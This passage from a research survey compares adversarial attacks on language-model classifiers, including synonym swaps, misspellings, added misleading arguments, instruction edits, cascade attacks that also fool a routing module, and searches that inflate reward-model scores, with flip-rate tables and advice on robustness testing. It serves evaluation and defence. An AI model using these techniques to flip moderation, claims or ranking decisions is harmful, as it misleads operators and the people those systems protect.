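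The 93.5% for Yahoo! Answers, from changing 1.1% of the words, is so high that it would be especially useful to know how often answers change without deliberately chosen words. A small model choosing among question topics without training for the task may often be close to undecided. The table doesn't show how many answers changed because of the chosen words and how many would have changed anyway. The paper's test with random starting words covered only an LSTM, not this model.

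### Chosen and unguided changes with hidden scores

Formento and colleagues come closer to a random control. They compared their attack with one in which the model itself rewrites the text with synonyms up to twenty times, without feedback from earlier attempts. They also ran SSPAttack, the label-only attack that starts from a heavily altered text, and tested whether ranking the words first improves their own method. The table shows the share of correct decisions flipped at a temperature near zero.

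| Model and test set | Unguided rewording | SSPAttack | Stated confidence, random word order | Stated confidence, ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3, AG News | 0.3% | 26.7% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 1.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% | 44.8% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 3.6% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 23.0% |
| Mistral, AG News | not reported | 20.0% | 38.3% | 49.6% |
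| Mistral, StrategyQA | 1.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |

Unguided and guided changes differ by at least a factor of five in every row that has both figures, even though the unguided method had up to twenty tries. The two methods drew on different synonyms and could change different numbers of words, so the comparison isn't matched. A model may also choose safer synonyms than a random draw.

The last two columns better isolate the effect of choosing which positions to change. Ranking raised the success rate by up to 11 percentage points on reviews and news but made little difference to Llama 3 on StrategyQA. StrategyQA questions are short, so the order matters little when an attack may change five words, just as it mattered little for BERT without a word limit.

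A stricter control would replace words at the same positions, drawing each replacement once from the same list of synonyms. Chan and colleagues held the positions fixed in experiments on small language models, but they measured prediction loss and generated text rather than label changes.

### A model that synonyms barely move

Jev is a typed decision model, a type of model that returns a decision in a fixed format with a probability or a confidence. Online services use these models for tasks such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. Hu and colleagues tested Jev with twelve kinds of edit. For most kinds, another language model proposed 24 versions per round, and Jev's answers guided the next round.

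Synonyms flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions, paraphrases 8.0% and reordered answer options 2.4%. Misspellings flipped 24.1%, but successful attacks needed a median of 578 queries. All of these rates are far above the noise floor of 0.17% and far below the 77.2% for an added argument that was plausible but wrong. In one example, Jev correctly matched a question about the daily limit on virtual cards to the option "limit". Edits to letters, words or sentences didn't change its answer, but an added argument that the answer must be the account balance did.

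Jev's low flip rate for synonyms, 9.1%, doesn't show that it is more robust than BERT. Hu and colleagues discarded altered texts when a review by language models found that the correct answer had changed, which removed 31% of the synonym versions. TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, flipped only 5% to 15% of BERT's decisions, so Jev's rate is ordinary for a test that rejects bad synonyms. The questions also favoured Jev, since most of their reference answers were ones it gave reliably, and such questions probably have wide margins.

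Hu and colleagues measured how much the search adds, though they didn't test random substitutions. For a sample of questions, they put the first version that the search proposed through the same review. Among the edits to letters, words and sentences, this flipped one decision in about 120 (0.8%). The full search flipped 13.4% of all eligible decisions with the same three kinds of edit. Because the sample had only one flip, the true rate without a search could be several percent, but the difference is still large.

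### Does size help?

GPT-4o was harder to flip than Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Formento and colleagues tested both with up to 20 synonyms per word, on about 100 texts from each set.

| Test set | Flipped, Llama 3 | Flipped, GPT-4o | Flipped, GPT-4o with a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.9% | 14.6% | 28.4% |
| AG News | 24.6% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| StrategyQA | 60.0% | 29.7% | 36.8% |

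The stronger attack ranked the words and tried up to 50 synonyms for each. It could change up to ten words in an SST-2 sentence and twenty in a news item. On SST-2, the attack eliminated GPT-4o's advantage, using 108 queries per success. Formento and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to scale. But the models also differ in training data and methods, and the samples are so small that the gap on SST-2 could be due to chance.

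Other comparisons don't show a steady benefit from size. In *PivotAttack*, DistilBERT flipped less often than the larger BERT on four of five test sets. Hu and colleagues sent the altered texts they had made for Jev to eight open models. Synonyms flipped 8.9% of decisions in the largest model, which has 9 billion parameters, and 3.2% in a model with 4 billion. These models also differ in design, and some were much less accurate to begin with.

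Testing the effect of size alone would require models from the same family, trained the same way and given the same prompt, with a new search for word substitutions against each model. Reusing texts altered to fool another model can make a large model look robust only because it differs from that model.

### Edits to the instruction

The wording of the instruction given to the model can also change its decisions. An outsider can rarely edit the instruction, but it accompanies every text, so an unlucky wording can affect thousands of decisions. *PromptRobust* (2023) attacked instructions by searching for damaging changes to their letters, words and sentences. These changes lowered the accuracy of the language models of that time on many tasks.

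More recent work has found large effects without a search. Tran summarises results by Romanou and colleagues (2026), who made small changes to the wording and layout of test inputs. Accuracy fell by up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change reversed which of two models scored higher. Wording accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's measured performance.

In Tran's own examples, doubling a space was enough to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The test compared the probabilities of the answer choices instead of generating text, so random token sampling can't explain the change. However, the edits changed the question, not a separate instruction.

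These results make it hard to judge how much choosing the edit to an instruction matters, because PromptRobust used a search to find its edits, Romanou and colleagues made unguided ones, and the two studies tested different models and tasks. A matched test would compare random and searched edits of the same size on the same instruction. *JevAdvBench* doesn't include this comparison, because none of its twelve methods edits the instruction.

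### Cascades of small and large models

To save money, some operators send each text to a small model first and pass it to a larger one only if a decision module, usually another small model, rejects the answer. A substitution that flips the small model's label may therefore not change the final decision if it also makes the module reject the answer, because the large model can then correct the error. To flip the final decision at the first stage, the attacker needs a wrong answer that the module accepts.

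Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, designed an attack for this situation. The attack adds a string of text with two parts, one aimed at the models that answer and the other at the decision module, and improves the parts in turn. Across nine test sets and 33 cascades, it lowered accuracy by up to 84.6%. An attacker can also try to raise costs by making the system call the large model unnecessarily, which increased token costs by up to 148.9%.

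These are the largest effects in a wide range of tests, not typical ones. The attack also adds text instead of replacing words, so the figures don't show how many substitutions would flip a decision. Sun and colleagues found their method stronger than the earlier attacks they tested. A random string of the same length would be the matched control for measuring how much the choice of text contributes.

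### Scoring and ranking

For a model that scores texts, the margin is the difference between two texts' scores, not the distance from a fixed boundary between classes. A decision flips when the worse text scores higher than the better one. For search rankings, Tamber and colleagues counted a set of edits as successful if an irrelevant passage rose to first place.

Their attacks nearly always fooled normally trained reward models, but relied on a very large search. The search kept 16 versions of the text and tested 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, so it could score up to about 131,000 versions of one answer. The averages of 49 to 98 edits given earlier count each failure as 512 edits, so successful attacks averaged roughly 46 to 73.

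Reward models are easy to fool with enough edits, but this isn't evidence that changing a few words is enough. The edits could also change the answer's meaning, so some of the higher scores may have been justified.

The closest thing to a random edit in that study is inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. This isn't a matched control for the word swaps, because an insertion counted as a success if it raised the score at all, while a swap had to change the order of two texts.

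### Choosing a robustness test

An operator who wants to know how reliable a system is for ordinary users should test it with random noise, because most people who write a review or a support request don't choose their words to fool a classifier. The test should use the kinds of variation ordinary users produce, such as typing errors, synonyms and extra spaces, and compare the results with reruns of the unedited texts. It should count every changed decision, not just the loss of accuracy. If none of 300 edited texts changes the decision, the true rate of changed decisions is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

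That figure doesn't apply to a writer who gains from a different decision and can query the system. Someone making an insurance claim or posting spam may try many versions and submit only the one that works. This calls for a worst-case test, which runs the strongest available search with as many queries as such a person could make. The tester then reruns the altered texts and asks readers whether the correct label has stayed the same. For Jev, edits to the wording flipped about 1% of decisions without a search and 13% with one, so a test without a search can be very misleading. Even the worst-case result is only a lower limit on the share of decisions that can flip.

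Some writers want to flip a decision but can query the system only a few times or not at all. They can practise on a similar model. The texts with synonym substitutions that Hu and colleagues had found against Jev flipped between 3.2% and 10.4% of the eight open models' correct decisions, without any further search. A test for this case should reuse texts made for other models.

Sending doubtful cases to a person doesn't remove the need for a worst-case test. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on Jev's decision only if its confidence is at least 0.8. Across all twelve kinds of edit, including added arguments and commands, 41.3% of the decisions that had been confident and correct fell below this threshold and would have gone to a person. Of those the service still acted on, 23.5% were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced errors to 7.9%, but the service could then handle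 only 37.7% of cases automatically.
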